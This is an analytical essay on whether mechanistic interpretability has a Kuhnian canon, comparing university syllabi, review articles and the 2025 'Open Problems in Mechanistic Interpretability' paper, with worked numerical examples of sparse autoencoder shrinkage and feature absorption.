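According to Stanford's *CS 221M Mechanistic Interpretability Syllabus*, a final project counts for 75% of the grade and participation for the rest. Students choose a published paper, reproduce one of its key figures and write an explanation that a classmate could follow. The *CS 221M Final Project Description* gives three examples that would earn full credit, including one based on *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*.

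Each group imitates a solved problem, as Kuhn described, but chooses which one. The paper must also be less than about five years old, which rules out "Zoom In", the canonical introduction at Berkeley.

### What the courses share

The table separates a course's core material from material that is optional or only named in an overview. For individual papers, it leaves out Stanford, whose schedule is organised mostly by method.

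| Paper or method | Central | Optional or only named |
|---|---|---|
| **Papers** | | |
| *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (ROME) | Northeastern, Berkeley, Tel Aviv | |
| The indirect object identification (IOI) circuit | Northeastern, Tel Aviv | |
| *Patchscopes*, on using a model to describe its own activations | Northeastern, Tel Aviv | |
| The logit lens | Northeastern | Tel Aviv |
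| Automated circuit discovery | Northeastern | Tel Aviv |
| *Towards Monosemanticity*, on SAEs | Berkeley | MIT |
| *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* | Berkeley | MIT |
| "Zoom In" | Berkeley | |
| Function vectors | Northeastern | |
| **Methods** | | |
| Probes | Northeastern, Berkeley (a kind that needs no labels), MIT, Tel Aviv, Stanford | |
| Causal interventions | Northeastern, Berkeley, Tel Aviv, Stanford | |
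| Steering | Northeastern, Berkeley, Stanford | Tel Aviv |
| SAEs | Berkeley, Tel Aviv | Northeastern, MIT, Stanford |
| Causal abstraction | Berkeley, Stanford | |
| Attribution graphs | Berkeley, MIT | |
| Natural language autoencoders | MIT | |
| Unlearning (removing knowledge from a model) | Berkeley | |

No paper is on all four reading lists, and only ROME is on three. It introduced causal tracing, the technique that ARENA has no exercises on. Researchers corrupt part of a prompt about, say, where the Eiffel Tower is, then use activation patching to see which activations restore the answer "Paris". In ROME, the results pointed to particular MLP layers, and the researchers edited weights there to change the model's answer.

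ROME came out of Bau's research, so his course was likely to include it, but instructors at Berkeley and Tel Aviv had less reason to. They don't treat it as settled. Geva and Gottesman's optional readings include a paper on surprising differences between where causal tracing locates a fact and where editing works. The Berkeley course covers when an intervention supports an explanation and when it is "merely a control knob." The paper that these courses most often share is therefore a doubtful exemplar.

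Bau and Geva both include the IOI circuit, which ARENA's influence alone would not explain, since both work in the field and could easily have chosen another circuit. But it is missing from Berkeley's list and MIT's. The 2021 framework for transformers is on none of the four lists, although it is popular in lectures. Minneker (2026), in *Interpretability*, and Riemenschneider (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Fundamentals*, take students through its equations. Perhaps lecturers still need it to explain how attention heads work, while reading groups expect people to know this already.

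The courses agree more about methods. A student from any of them would probably recognise a probe, and a student from four of them would know how to test a claim by changing an activation. Some of the remaining differences come from who teaches the course. Atticus Geiger, who led the work on causal abstraction, is one of the Stanford instructors, and Mor Geva, who teaches in Tel Aviv, assigns her own influential paper on MLP layers.

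### Trained like physicists or like sociologists?

All of these courses assign or draw on research papers, but that alone doesn't make them like the social science courses Kuhn described, in which students judge between rival authors. Kuhn allowed that some science programmes assign papers in their most advanced courses, to cover material that begins roughly where the textbooks stop. Four of the five interpretability courses are for graduate students or expect a background in machine learning. But interpretability has few textbooks for the papers to build on.

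The early exercises in Tel Aviv and the notebooks at Stanford come closest to the science training Kuhn described. Minneker's lecture includes a small exercise of the same kind. Students get a table of scores for which word follows which in a transformer with no layers, and have two minutes to say what the model predicts after "the" and after "sat". The highest score after "the" is 2.4, for "cat", and the highest after "sat" is 3.1, for "on", so each question has one right answer.

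Later in the same lecture, the class votes on whether various claims work, remain open or are wishful thinking, including the claim that SAE features correspond to concepts people can interpret. The instructor then reveals suggested answers, so the exercise stops short of asking students to decide for themselves. But the lecture is inconsistent about what is settled. It calls induction heads and the IOI circuit "real, validated, causal findings", then lists how to verify that a circuit is the real mechanism as one of the field's unsolved problems.

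A second Northeastern course, Byron Wallace's *Actionable Interpretability* (2026), is much closer to Kuhn's picture of the social sciences. Students play two reviewers, one who praises a paper and one who criticises it. Playing these roles and leading discussions together count for 40% of the grade. In the session on SAEs, students read a paper on extracting interpretable features alongside one reporting that SAEs can also interpret a transformer with random weights. If an SAE finds sensible-looking features in an untrained network, finding them in a trained network is weaker evidence of what that network has learned. A later session pairs the 2025 paper on open problems with one called *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm*.

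MAIA's debate about deceptive AI is less of a problem for a canon, because people can disagree about whether a tool will make AI safe and still use it in the same way. Wallace's pairing on SAEs raises a more serious problem because it concerns what the tool measures. The Berkeley readings on causal tests do too. By Kuhn's account, such disputes suggest that a field lacks a secure paradigm.

Graduate seminars in established sciences also teach students to criticise papers, so some of the emphasis on criticism in interpretability courses may just be good teaching. A fairer test would be whether students in an older field's seminars also have to argue about what counts as a successful measurement.

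## Review articles on mechanistic interpretability compared

People who write review articles have to explain how papers fit together, while a teacher can assign ten papers without doing so. Review writers also define the field, divide it into parts, and decide which results deserve several pages and which deserve a line. If interpretability has a canon, people who write reviews independently should make similar choices.

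Four long reviews differ in their audiences and aims. Räuker, Ho and colleagues wrote *Toward Transparent AI* (2022), a survey of over 300 works, for engineers who want to find and fix faults in neural networks. Bereska and Gavves wrote *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) as an introduction for AI researchers, because the most accessible introductions were scattered across blog posts and lists, several of them by Olah and Nanda. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues wrote *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) to show how people can use interpretability to improve language models. In *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), Barez, Wu and colleagues spent more than 120 pages on whether understanding a model makes it safer, which they think many researchers have assumed and few have tested.

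| Review | Definition of the field | Main divisions | Explained at length | Open problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Räuker and colleagues, 2022 | "Inner" interpretability: explaining a network's internal structures in terms people understand | Weights, neurons, subnetworks and internal representations | Many methods and their hazards, with no central result | Benchmarks, dependence on expert labour, finding unknown faults |
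| Bereska and Gavves, 2024 | Reverse engineering a network into algorithms and concepts people understand | Core concepts, methods of observation and intervention, current research, safety | Superposition in a toy model, SAEs, activation patching | Scale, automation, unclear concepts, lack of standards |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2026 | Reverse engineering a network into understandable components and causal mechanisms | Objects to study, ways to locate them, ways to steer them, applications | Attention heads, SAEs, causal tracing | Turning findings into better models, the cost and accuracy of SAEs |
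| Barez and colleagues, 2026 | Studying a model's internals and making causal claims by intervening on them | Features, circuits, representations, training, research orientations, safety | SAEs and their relatives, induction heads, evaluation | When mechanistic understanding is necessary, how to evaluate it, whether it scales |

In 2022, mechanistic interpretability was only a small part of interpretability. Räuker and colleagues described it as an ambitious goal for future work and said it had so far succeeded only on small models and simple tasks, with meticulous effort from experts. They covered 18 kinds of method and discussed circuits, one of the 18, in a single paragraph. Two years later, Bereska and Gavves published a review devoted to mechanistic interpretability.

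The complaint about standards has changed much less. Räuker and colleagues called the state of interpretability research "largely unproductive", partly because researchers mistook hypotheses for conclusions and reported only their best cases. If a picture generated to excite a neuron looks like a dog, for example, that suggests the neuron detects dogs. A better test is to predict that the neuron will respond more to photographs with dogs than to others, and then check. Räuker and colleagues preferred to test whether the explanation helps somebody do something useful, such as find a flaw that another person has planted in the network. In 2026, Barez and colleagues still considered evaluation and safety benchmarks the field's most pressing open problems. So the reviews agree fairly well that the field lacks a shared way to tell success from failure, which Kuhn thought puzzles require.

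Two more reviews from 2024 introduce research on language models. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) is a guide for newcomers arranged by research question, with the techniques, the ways to evaluate an answer and the main findings under each. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando and colleagues, 2024) is the review that Nanda recommends. Bereska and Gavves described the two as similar, concise technical introductions, but Zhang and colleagues grouped Ferrando's primer with works of scientific discovery and Rai's review with works that move towards practical use. They also put Räuker's survey in the scientific discovery group, although it ends with a call for a "paradigm shift toward engineering."

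### The border around the field

There is more agreement about how mechanistic interpretability relates to its neighbours. Bereska and Gavves distinguished four approaches to interpretability:

- Behavioural research compares a model's inputs with its outputs.
- Attribution measures how much each part of the input affected the output.
- Concept-based research looks for high-level ideas, such as truth, in the activations.
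- Mechanistic research looks for the causal steps between input and output.

Barez and colleagues use the same four approaches in their table comparing interpretability methods. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) lists three, which are models simple enough to read directly, *post hoc* explanations, and mechanistic interpretability. It therefore separates mechanistic from post hoc methods, whereas Bereska and Gavves labelled nearly every mechanistic method post hoc. The conflict is mostly verbal, since Bereska and Gavves meant that researchers apply the method after training, while the newer overview uses the term for explanations of individual predictions. But a newcomer who read both could easily think that the reviewers disagreed about activation patching.

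The reviewers do not always keep to their own stated scope either. Barez and colleagues require a mechanistic analysis to examine the model's internals and to make causal claims by intervening on them. They admit that tracing behaviour back to the training data meets neither requirement, but they give it a chapter because researchers increasingly combine it with mechanistic work. They consider causal abstraction arguably mechanistic, but cover it only briefly because it needs a different theoretical framework. Causal abstraction was part of the core material in the Berkeley and Stanford courses.

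### Where to put a sparse autoencoder

SAEs are a good test of whether the reviews share a scheme, because the mathematics hardly varies. Bereska and Gavves and Zhang and colleagues give nearly the same equations in different symbols. Leaving out the constant terms, they are

a = ReLU(W_enc x)

x̂ = W_dec a

loss = |x − x̂|² + λ Σ_j |a_j|

Here x is a list of activations from the model, and a measures how strongly each learned feature is present. ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. The SAE rebuilds the activations as x̂, and training penalises it for inaccuracy and for the total strength of the features it uses. λ sets the weight of the second penalty.

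Suppose x is (3, 4) and λ is 1. An SAE could use two features that point along (1, 0) and (0, 1), with strengths 3 and 4. The reconstruction is perfect and the loss is 7. If the dictionary also contains a feature that points along (0.6, 0.8), that feature alone gives a perfect reconstruction at strength 5, with a loss of 5. Training therefore favors the single feature, even if the model used the two numbers for separate purposes. Reducing the strength to 4.5 adds an error of 0.25 but lowers the total loss to 4.75. Bereska and Gavves mention this systematic underestimation, known as *shrinkage*, and a design that reduces it by separating the choice of features from the estimate of their strength.

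The reviewers put SAEs and activation patching in different places:

| Review | SAEs | Activation patching |
|---|---|---|
| Räuker and colleagues, 2022 | Other autoencoders appear under training networks to separate concepts | The nearest category is perturbing or removing neurons |
| Bereska and Gavves, 2024 | Observation | Intervention |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2026 | Their features are objects to study, alongside neurons and attention heads | Locating, under "causal attribution" |
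| Barez and colleagues, 2026 | Feature extraction | Circuit analysis |

These choices affect what SAEs seem to establish. Bereska and Gavves treated an SAE as a way to look for features that already existed in the network. They defined a feature first as a unit of representation that cannot be broken down into simpler independent ones, and second as whatever the network would assign to a single neuron if it had enough neurons. They also thought it safer to assume that some features would make no sense to people. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (2025) instead defines features as interpretable.

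Zhang and colleagues define an SAE feature as a row of the matrix W_dec. This is much more precise than the older definition, and it is practical for selecting a feature and changing its strength. But it means that even a badly trained SAE has features. Researchers must then check separately whether the model uses them, whereas the older definition counted something as a feature only if the model used it.

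The reviewers also cited different theoretical results. Räuker and colleagues cited a proof that no method can separate the underlying factors in unlabelled data without assumptions about the model and the data. Bereska and Gavves cited work showing that autoencoders can recover the true features when those features are sparse and never negative. These results can both be right, because sparsity is the kind of assumption the first proof requires. Nobody has shown that the features of a large language model meet that assumption.

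By 2026, reviewers had more to say about how SAEs fail. Zhang and colleagues still call an SAE a "microscope", but warn that small reconstruction errors may accumulate and change the model's behaviour. Barez and colleagues have separate sections on features that never activate, duplicate features, features that absorb or split into others, and dictionaries that change when training is repeated. They warn that many features may be illusory or play no causal role. By their second criterion, training an SAE is not mechanistic research until somebody intervenes on the features it found, but their comparison table lists SAEs as an example of a mechanistic method.

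### What does activation patching establish?

Reviewers describe the activation patching procedure in much the same way. The conclusions researchers can draw from it depend on the direction of the swap, as Bereska and Gavves explained with two simple cases.

Restoring an activation tests whether it is sufficient for the right answer, and disabling it tests whether it is necessary. (The caption to the diagram in their review reverses the two.) Suppose heads A and B are active on the original sentence but not on a changed one, and either head alone is enough to produce the right answer. Restoring A's activation while the model processes the changed sentence brings the answer back, but disabling A on the original sentence has no effect because B is still working. Researchers would find A by restoring it and miss it by disabling it. The backup heads in the IOI circuit are a real example close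 to this case. If the answer instead requires both heads, restoring A alone has no effect, while disabling it destroys the answer.

Zhang and colleagues call this kind of intervention the "gold standard" for locating the components responsible for a behaviour, and they think the evidence it provides is definitive. Their main example is causal tracing, the technique from ROME, applied to a prompt about the Space Needle that a model should complete with "Seattle". The results suggested that early MLP layers retrieve the fact at the position of the landmark's name, and that later attention heads carry it to the end of the sentence.

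Barez and colleagues also use causal tracing as an example, but to illustrate incompleteness. Researchers may correctly find that an MLP layer retrieves a fact about Paris and still miss other routes by which the model reaches the same answer. Barez and colleagues also cite evidence that locating a mechanism doesn't guarantee that researchers can control the behaviour by changing it. They treat the causal tracing result as a warning, while the other review, published the same year, presents it as a model of good practice.

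The reviewers agree that an intervention is better evidence than a correlation and that restoring certain activations brings the answer back, but they disagree about how far that result supports an explanation of the behaviour. The experiment alone can't settle this.

### The dispute over the word "mechanistic"

Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, argued that part of the confusion comes from the name of the field. They found four meanings in use:

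1. In the narrow technical sense, research is mechanistic if it explains a network by its causal mechanisms.
2. In the broad technical sense, any description of a model's internals is mechanistic.
3. In the narrow cultural sense, the word refers to work by a particular community.
4. In the broad cultural sense, it covers all interpretability research in AI, especially on language models.

The work on induction heads is mechanistic in all four senses. A computational linguist's work training a probe to detect plural nouns is mechanistic in only the second and fourth. Some researchers want a definition even narrower than the first, one that requires a complete causal path from input to output. The work on induction heads would not meet that definition, because someone would also have to explain how the model notices a repeated pattern and how it turns the attended word into a prediction.

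According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish circuit analysis from *saliency maps*, which highlight the pixels that most affect an image classifier's answer. Circuit analysis was new in computer vision, but when Olah's group turned to language models in 2021, researchers in natural language processing (NLP) had been studying the internals of such models for years. They had looked at neurons, attention and probes, and since 2018 they had held a popular workshop called BlackboxNLP.

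The newcomers often arrived through AI safety and had little contact with these researchers. Until mid-2023, they mostly shared their work on blogs, forums and chat servers or at invitation-only workshops. Many NLP researchers didn't know the other community was growing. When the newcomers began to publish at academic conferences, NLP researchers accused them of ignoring earlier work and rediscovering its results. One NLP researcher, Jacob Andreas, joked that it was "that time of the year when we reinvent probing again."

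The boundary between the communities produced some odd classifications. In his 2022 guide, Nanda credited activation patching to the ROME paper and classified the technique, but not ROME itself, as mechanistic. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that two groups had applied the technique to neural networks in 2020, before ROME. They also think NLP researchers eventually adopted the word "mechanistic" partly because it attracted students and grants.

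Both authors have published on the NLP side of this history, and they criticize the newer community more than the older one for not reading the other's work. But they credit the newer community with making interpretability popular and with studying how attention heads work in pairs, when earlier research had mostly described single heads. They want the two communities to work together.

### Replies to Saphra and Wiegreffe

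The most direct reply to their question is philosophical. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that a science may be only a "grab-bag of associations", like Wittgenstein's games. They propose a technical definition anyway, and a companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), spells out its four conditions. A mechanistic explanation must be about the network rather than the software around it, refer to real things inside the network, trace a continuous causal chain and make falsifiable predictions.

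This definition goes further than the first of Saphra and Wiegreffe's meanings. Its condition about real things is hard for an attribution graph to meet, because the graph describes a substitute network. The definition may be a good standard for future work, but it does not match what most people mean by the word, and Kuhn would not have expected a mature field to need such a definition.

*Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) gives a similar history, including the complaint about rediscovery, but concludes that the term "mechanistic interpretability" is not yet widely adopted in academia. This fits poorly with Saphra and Wiegreffe's account of NLP researchers embracing the term, and with the view of Barez and colleagues that scattered research communities have increasingly converged under it.

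Saphra is one of the 27 authors of that last review. Others include Hassan Sajjad, who has surveyed research on individual neurons in NLP, Mor Geva, who teaches the Tel Aviv course, and Barez, who approaches the subject from AI safety. The review cites "Mechanistic?" as a reason to use terms more carefully. For each method, it aims to state the assumptions, the claim the method supports and how strong that claim is, so that readers can separate disagreements about evidence from disagreements about words. The authors' collaboration is probably better evidence than any definition that the communities are coming together.

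### Do the two communities cite the same founding works?

If the split still affected the literature, we would expect reviewers from different backgrounds to cite different classics. Bereska and Gavves wrote for readers interested in AI safety, Saphra and Wiegreffe wrote as NLP researchers, Zhang and colleagues focused on improving language models, and Barez and colleagues came from both communities. All four groups cite these works:

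- the paper on induction heads
- the paper on the IOI circuit
- ROME
- the original post on the logit lens
- *Towards Monosemanticity*, Anthropic's 2023 paper on SAEs
- another 2023 paper, led by Hoagy Cunningham, that applied SAEs to language models

This overlap is considerable and includes work from inside and outside the community around Anthropic. The six works date from 2020 to 2023, so the communities seem to share a set of classics from recent research.

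The reviews differ more about where to begin the history. Barez and colleagues go back to Geoffrey Hinton's 1986 work on distributed representations, and even to a 1969 study of what simple networks can compute. Saphra and Wiegreffe begin their account of NLP interpretability in 2016, and complain that popular tutorials on mechanistic interpretability often begin in 2021 or 2022. Bereska and Gavves cite a lot of older NLP research, but mainly as a source of methods. They suggest that NLP researchers mostly used probing to study high-level concepts, whereas mechanistic researchers want to use it to uncover computations, but they concede that the distinction is not clear-cut.

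Some safety-minded reviewers also knew the older work. Räuker and colleagues, whose 2022 survey had support from the Long-Term Future Fund, covered probes and attention and cited standard NLP papers on both. The complaint about reinvention seems more justified for some research papers and tutorials than for the reviews.

Shared citations are weaker evidence of a canon because the reviewers did not work independently. Barez and colleagues say they build on the reviews by Bereska, Zhang, Ferrando and Rai. Their co-author Ziyu Yao also worked on Rai's review, and Geva and Stella Biderman worked on *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. *Explainability of Large Language Models* illustrates circuits with a diagram of an induction circuit from Rai and colleagues. Kuhn expected textbooks in a mature science to repeat the same illustrations, but here they recur partly because reviewers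 borrow from one another.

Very short summaries are a better sign of a canon because they have room for only a few topics. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a broad survey, has only one paragraph on mechanistic interpretability. That paragraph starts with induction heads, then turns to the idea, developed by Geva and her colleagues, that MLP layers act as memories. On this account, the first set of weights in a layer detects a pattern, and the second adds the associated information. Zhang and colleagues also use this idea to explain what MLP layers do. The topic lists ARENA advertised in 2026 don't include it, so someone who judged the canon by that course alone might overlook it.

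### Catalogue or textbook?

A sceptic could accept all this and still argue that students can't learn from the reviews what they would learn from a textbook. Physics students learn which results to rely on by solving problems that depend on them. Readers of a review can find out which methods are available, but if the reviewers sort methods without ranking them, readers don't learn which ones to rely on.

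*Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) lists its inclusion criteria in a table. It covers circuit analysis, SAEs, transcoders and steering vectors, and excludes non-technical position papers and "outdated works" that contribute neither to the foundations nor to recent methods. Like the textbooks Kuhn described, it keeps the parts of the past that lead to the present. But the criteria select papers by subject and type, so a paper can meet them even if its results are unreliable.

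Some reviewers do rank methods. Bereska and Gavves put three ways of testing an explanation in order of strictness, with causal abstraction first and causal scrubbing last. Zhang and colleagues rank methods for finding important components by the strength of their evidence and by how much computation they need. A researcher might start with the components that have the largest activations, which is quick but can pick out a component whose effect a later layer cancels. Activation patching gives much stronger evidence, but it needs a separate run for each component, so testing all 144 heads of GPT-2 Small takes 144 runs for each pair of prompts.

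Between these two is a shortcut that uses calculus. If F is the model's score for some answer and o is an activation, then for a small change Δo,

F(o + Δo) − F(o) ≈ ∇F · Δo

The gradient, ∇F, measures how quickly the score changes with small changes in o. One backward pass through the network can compute it for every component at once. Estimates based on the gradient may be poor for large changes, because the score may not keep changing at the same rate, so researchers use them to decide which components to patch.

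A student who follows this order of work learns something about which evidence to trust, but the reviewers rank methods much more readily than results. The student could learn from them that patching is better than correlation and still not know whether the explanation of how a model recalls "Seattle" is complete enough to build on.

The opposing argument is that a stable classification is already a form of agreement, because people have to recognise the same things before they can sort them in the same way. Some evidence supports this. The four approaches to interpretability were the same in 2024 and 2026. Bereska and Gavves included superposition, universality and the idea that features are directions among their core hypotheses. Barez and colleagues keep all three, though they no longer count two hypotheses about language models as simulators among the core ones. *Mechanist* (2026), a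 paper on an AI system for running interpretability experiments, sorts the system's 32 methods into eleven families, two of which, "magnitude analysis" and "vocabulary projection", have the same names as categories in Zhang's review.

Almost every review divides mechanistic interpretability differently at the top level. Reviewers have divided it by part of the network, by observation and intervention, by research question, and by the steps an engineer would take. Most of the recent schemes include probes, SAEs and patching, but this shared content is closer to a list of tools than to a classification. Even if the reviews used identical labels, that would be little evidence that researchers applied them in the same way. In Kuhn's example, a sociologist finds that all physicists write f = ma but still doesn't know how they apply it.

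Barez and colleagues, who say they did not want to write a catalogue, introduce each method through the problem that led people to invent it, and they provide notebooks in which readers can reproduce important findings. They return to induction heads three times, to show how researchers extract features, how researchers test circuits, and how features and circuits develop during training. A mechanics course returns to the pendulum in the same way, and this repeated use makes induction heads the best candidate for an exemplar in any of the reviews.

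The same review is less like a textbook in how it treats the purpose of the research. Barez and colleagues describe six orientations, including the pragmatic programme favoured by Nanda's team and the ambitious one favoured by Gao, and explain the trade-offs without choosing one. That suits readers who have to decide what to work on, but Kuhn associated this kind of choice with the education of social scientists.

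For comparison, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) is a textbook on the theory of deep learning, with a chapter on mechanistic interpretability. The chapter starts with what students should be able to do by the end, such as using patching, ablation and steering to test a hypothesis. It defines a mechanistic explanation as one that is localised, made of parts that fit together, predictive on new examples and testable by intervention. The explanation must also specify which behaviour and inputs it covers. By that standard, the IOI circuit is an explanation of how GPT-2 Small completes one type of sentence, and a student could check how well it predicts the model's behaviour on new sentences.

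## The 2025 paper "Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability"

A list of unsolved problems can be good evidence about a field, because researchers who agree on what would solve a problem already share some standards. Twenty-nine researchers published such a list, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, in 2025. Neel Nanda is one of them, but the list differs greatly from the 200 problems he wrote for beginners. It has no difficulty grades and few first projects, and readers have to find the problems in 36 pages of prose.

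### What the 29 signatures mean

Apollo Research put together *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* for Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation that paid for the work and commented on it at several stages. Lee Sharkey of Apollo managed the project and reconciled the contributions. His colleague Bilal Chughtai did much of the writing and made all the figures. The other authors helped draft sections and commented on versions. The paper appeared online in January 2025 and in the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* that September.

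The paper's 29 authors came from 18 organisations by their own count. Six worked at Apollo, three at Anthropic and three at MIT. They include David Bau, Mor Geva, Atticus Geiger, Jack Lindsey and Tom McGrath, who had pointed out by 2020 how much interpretability resembled Kuhn's pre-paradigmatic fields. Chris Olah, Leo Gao, Saphra and Wiegreffe are not among them. Kuhn thought a specialty typically had perhaps a hundred members, so 29 people would be a large part of one, though hardly a random sample.

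In January, the authors described the paper as Apollo's synthesis of their views, and added that it did not necessarily reflect the views of any individual author or institution. Disclaimers like this are common in joint reports and don't indicate a quarrel. But this one limits what readers can infer from the author list, because some of the authors may disagree with any particular sentence. The paper records no votes or dissents, and its note on contributions doesn't list who drafted each section.

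The signatures are better evidence about the list as a whole. Someone who thought SAEs had no serious faults, or that researchers already knew how to check a circuit, would probably not have signed. So the paper is fairly good evidence of what these people consider unsolved, but much weaker evidence that they agree on what a solution would look like. An editor reconciling 29 people also tends to choose wording that none of them will object to, which can make a dispute look like shared uncertainty.

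### Two ways to study a network

"Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability" defines the field as work on the mechanisms behind a network's *generalisation*, its ability to handle inputs that were not in its training data. The paper contrasts this with building models simple enough to read directly and with explaining why a model made one particular decision. Mechanistic researchers ask how a model solves a whole class of problems. Attribution graphs, which cover one prompt at a time, fit this definition rather badly, although the paper cites them as progress.

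The paper has three main parts. The first, which takes up about half the paper, is about methods and foundations. The second is about applications, such as monitoring AI systems for dangerous reasoning, and the third, only three pages long, is about social and institutional problems.

The paper's section on methods describes two approaches that work in opposite directions. In *reverse engineering*, researchers split a network into components, then work out what each one does. In *concept-based interpretability*, they start with a concept people already have, such as grammatical number, and usually use a probe to look for the part of the network that represents it.

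A probe is simple to train, but it can only find what somebody thought to look for. Probing might miss a strategy like that of the network that learned modular addition by treating numbers as angles. Nobody would have thought to probe for angles without some idea of what the network was doing, and the authors note that researchers understood its strategy only in retrospect.

### Reverse engineering in three steps

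The authors compare reverse engineering a network to reverse engineering an engine or a piece of software:

1. Decompose the network into simpler parts.
2. Describe what each part does and how the parts interact.
3. Validate the description by testing it.

If a description fails its test, researchers have to change either the description or the decomposition, but they can't tell from the failure which one was wrong. A physics student who gets a wrong answer about a falling body can at least assume that the body was a sensible thing to study.

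#### Decomposing the network

None of the obvious parts of a network, the neurons, attention heads and layers that its designers put there, works well as a unit. Neurons and heads each respond to several unrelated things, and some representations seem to span more than one layer.

Older statistical methods, such as principal component analysis, look for groups of neurons that vary together. They can't find more directions than there are neurons, but if superposition is right, a layer of 1,000 neurons might represent 10,000 features. SAEs were supposed to get past this limit. The paper makes so many criticisms of SAEs that they need separate treatment below.

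#### Describing the parts

The simplest way to find out what activates a component is to look at the inputs that activate it most. "Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability" argues that people trust this method too much. In one study of BERT, an older language model, people gave the same direction different meanings depending on which collection of text the examples came from. Researchers can also find a plausible theme in the top examples for an arbitrary direction, so a convincing theme does not show that the direction is a real unit of the network.

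*Attribution methods* are meant to measure how much each part of the input contributed to a component's activity or to the output. Some gradient-based methods gave much the same result regardless of what the model had learned. An adversary can also train a model so that these methods produce any picture they choose.

Other methods start from a component's effects. The logit lens shows only the component's direct effect on the output, not its indirect effects through later layers. Activation patching captures both, but takes a great deal of compute when an SAE has millions of components to test.

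#### Validating the description

The authors write that treating hypotheses as conclusions has "regrettably been commonplace" in the field. Räuker and colleagues had made the same complaint in 2022. The authors suggest several tests, and the later ones are mostly harder to pass:

- Predict how the component will respond to new inputs, or what will happen if somebody disables it.
- Predict unusual failures, or design an input that causes one.
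- Build a replacement by hand, as Olah's group did for curve detectors, and check that the network still works.
- Use the explanation to do something useful, such as remove a fault.
- Do it at least as well as people who never looked inside the network.

"Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability" calls the last of these the highest standard, and says that interpretability methods have not consistently proved useful when researchers test them this way on tasks they did not pick for the purpose.

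Even tiny networks can be hard to explain conclusively. Chughtai and two other groups studied small networks that had learned the same kind of mathematical task, and "Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability" cites their three papers as a case in which different approaches produced different explanations. This counts against the idea that algorithmic tasks are safe puzzles, because a researcher can know the right outputs without knowing how the network computes them.

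The authors also regret that researchers have not agreed on a common set of networks to study. They ask what the fruit fly of interpretability should be. An ideal choice would be cheap, open and representative of other models, with public training data and several copies trained from different random starting points. So far, researchers have mostly used GPT-2 or the modular addition network, which meet only some of these criteria. Sharing a network would make it easier to check each other's results and build on the same tools. But the authors warn that if the field studied only such networks, its findings might be true but have no practical use.

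### Are circuits under the streetlight?

The paper takes as a case study the usual procedure for finding a circuit, which is modeled on the work on indirect object identification (IOI). Besides faithfulness, researchers check a finished circuit for *minimality* (no unnecessary parts) and *completeness* (nothing important left out).

One objection in the paper is that a circuit may describe only the average case. Joseph Miller, one of the paper's 29 authors, had found with his colleagues that a circuit's performance varied a lot between examples of the same task. For example, a circuit might keep 130% of the model's performance on one sentence, 90% on a second and 41% on a third. Its average would be 87%, the same as the IOI circuit's score, but it would describe the model well only on the second sentence.

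"Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability" also argues that much of the field has done *streetlight interpretability*, named after the joke about the man who looks for his keys under the streetlight because the light is better there. Researchers chose tasks like IOI because they were easy to define and study, so their results give a misleading impression of how hard it is to find the circuit for an arbitrary behaviour.

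Kuhn would not have considered this a fault in itself, as long as the exemplar later worked on harder cases. "Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability" reports that attempts to study arbitrary circuits have gone less well. If that continues, IOI will not have been much of an exemplar, even though it was a successful explanation.

### What is wrong with sparse autoencoders?

The authors group SAEs with transcoders and a related method under the name *sparse dictionary learning*. They describe it as the most popular way to decompose a network without labels, and list eight limitations. They call a direction in the learned dictionary a *latent*, because people already use "feature" for several things. A latent belongs to the SAE, and researchers hope it matches a feature of the model.

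#### The part that is left over

Researchers measure an SAE's reconstruction error by replacing the model's activations with the SAE's reconstructions and checking how much worse the model performs. When OpenAI researchers did this to GPT-4 in 2024, using an SAE with 16 million latents, the model did about as well as one trained with 10% of GPT-4's computing power. In GPT-2 Small, performance fell by 10% when the SAE was trained on text for one task, and by 40% when it was trained on the full range of text.

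Other researchers found that they could predict much of the error's size and direction from the original activations with a linear formula, so the error isn't just noise. This suggests that SAEs systematically miss some kind of structure, although it also gives researchers a clue about where to look for it.

A larger dictionary reduces the error, but at the limit it could have a separate latent for every piece of data and reconstruct the activations perfectly without giving a useful explanation. Researchers can instead keep the error in a separate node, as attribution graphs do. The latents and the error then add up to the original activations, but the authors point out that the error node contains everything still unexplained.

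#### Absorption, with numbers

SAE training rewards *sparsity*, where only a few latents are active at a time. The authors doubt that sparser descriptions are always easier to understand, partly because of *feature absorption*, in which a general latent stops responding in cases that a narrower latent already covers.

In an invented example, a model uses the direction (1, 0) for "starts with S" and the direction (0, 1) for "is the word *snake*". Its activations are (1, 1) for "snake" and (1, 0) for every other word that starts with S, such as "sun". The SAE has room for two latents, each of length 1.

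| Dictionary | Latents | Total strength for "sun" | Total strength for "snake" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 1 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| B | (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71) | 1 | 1.41 |

Both dictionaries can reconstruct every word perfectly, so their losses differ only in the penalty for total strength. On 100 words that start with S, including 10 that are "snake", dictionary A has a total strength of 90 + 20 = 110 and dictionary B has 90 + 14.1 = 104.1. Training therefore favors B, even though A matches the model's own features. (Allowing for shrinkage changes the numbers, but B still has the lower loss if λ is 1.) The encoder can easily produce B. If the activations are (x₁, x₂), the first latent is x₁ − x₂, which is 1 for "sun" and 0 for "snake", and the second is 1.41x₂.

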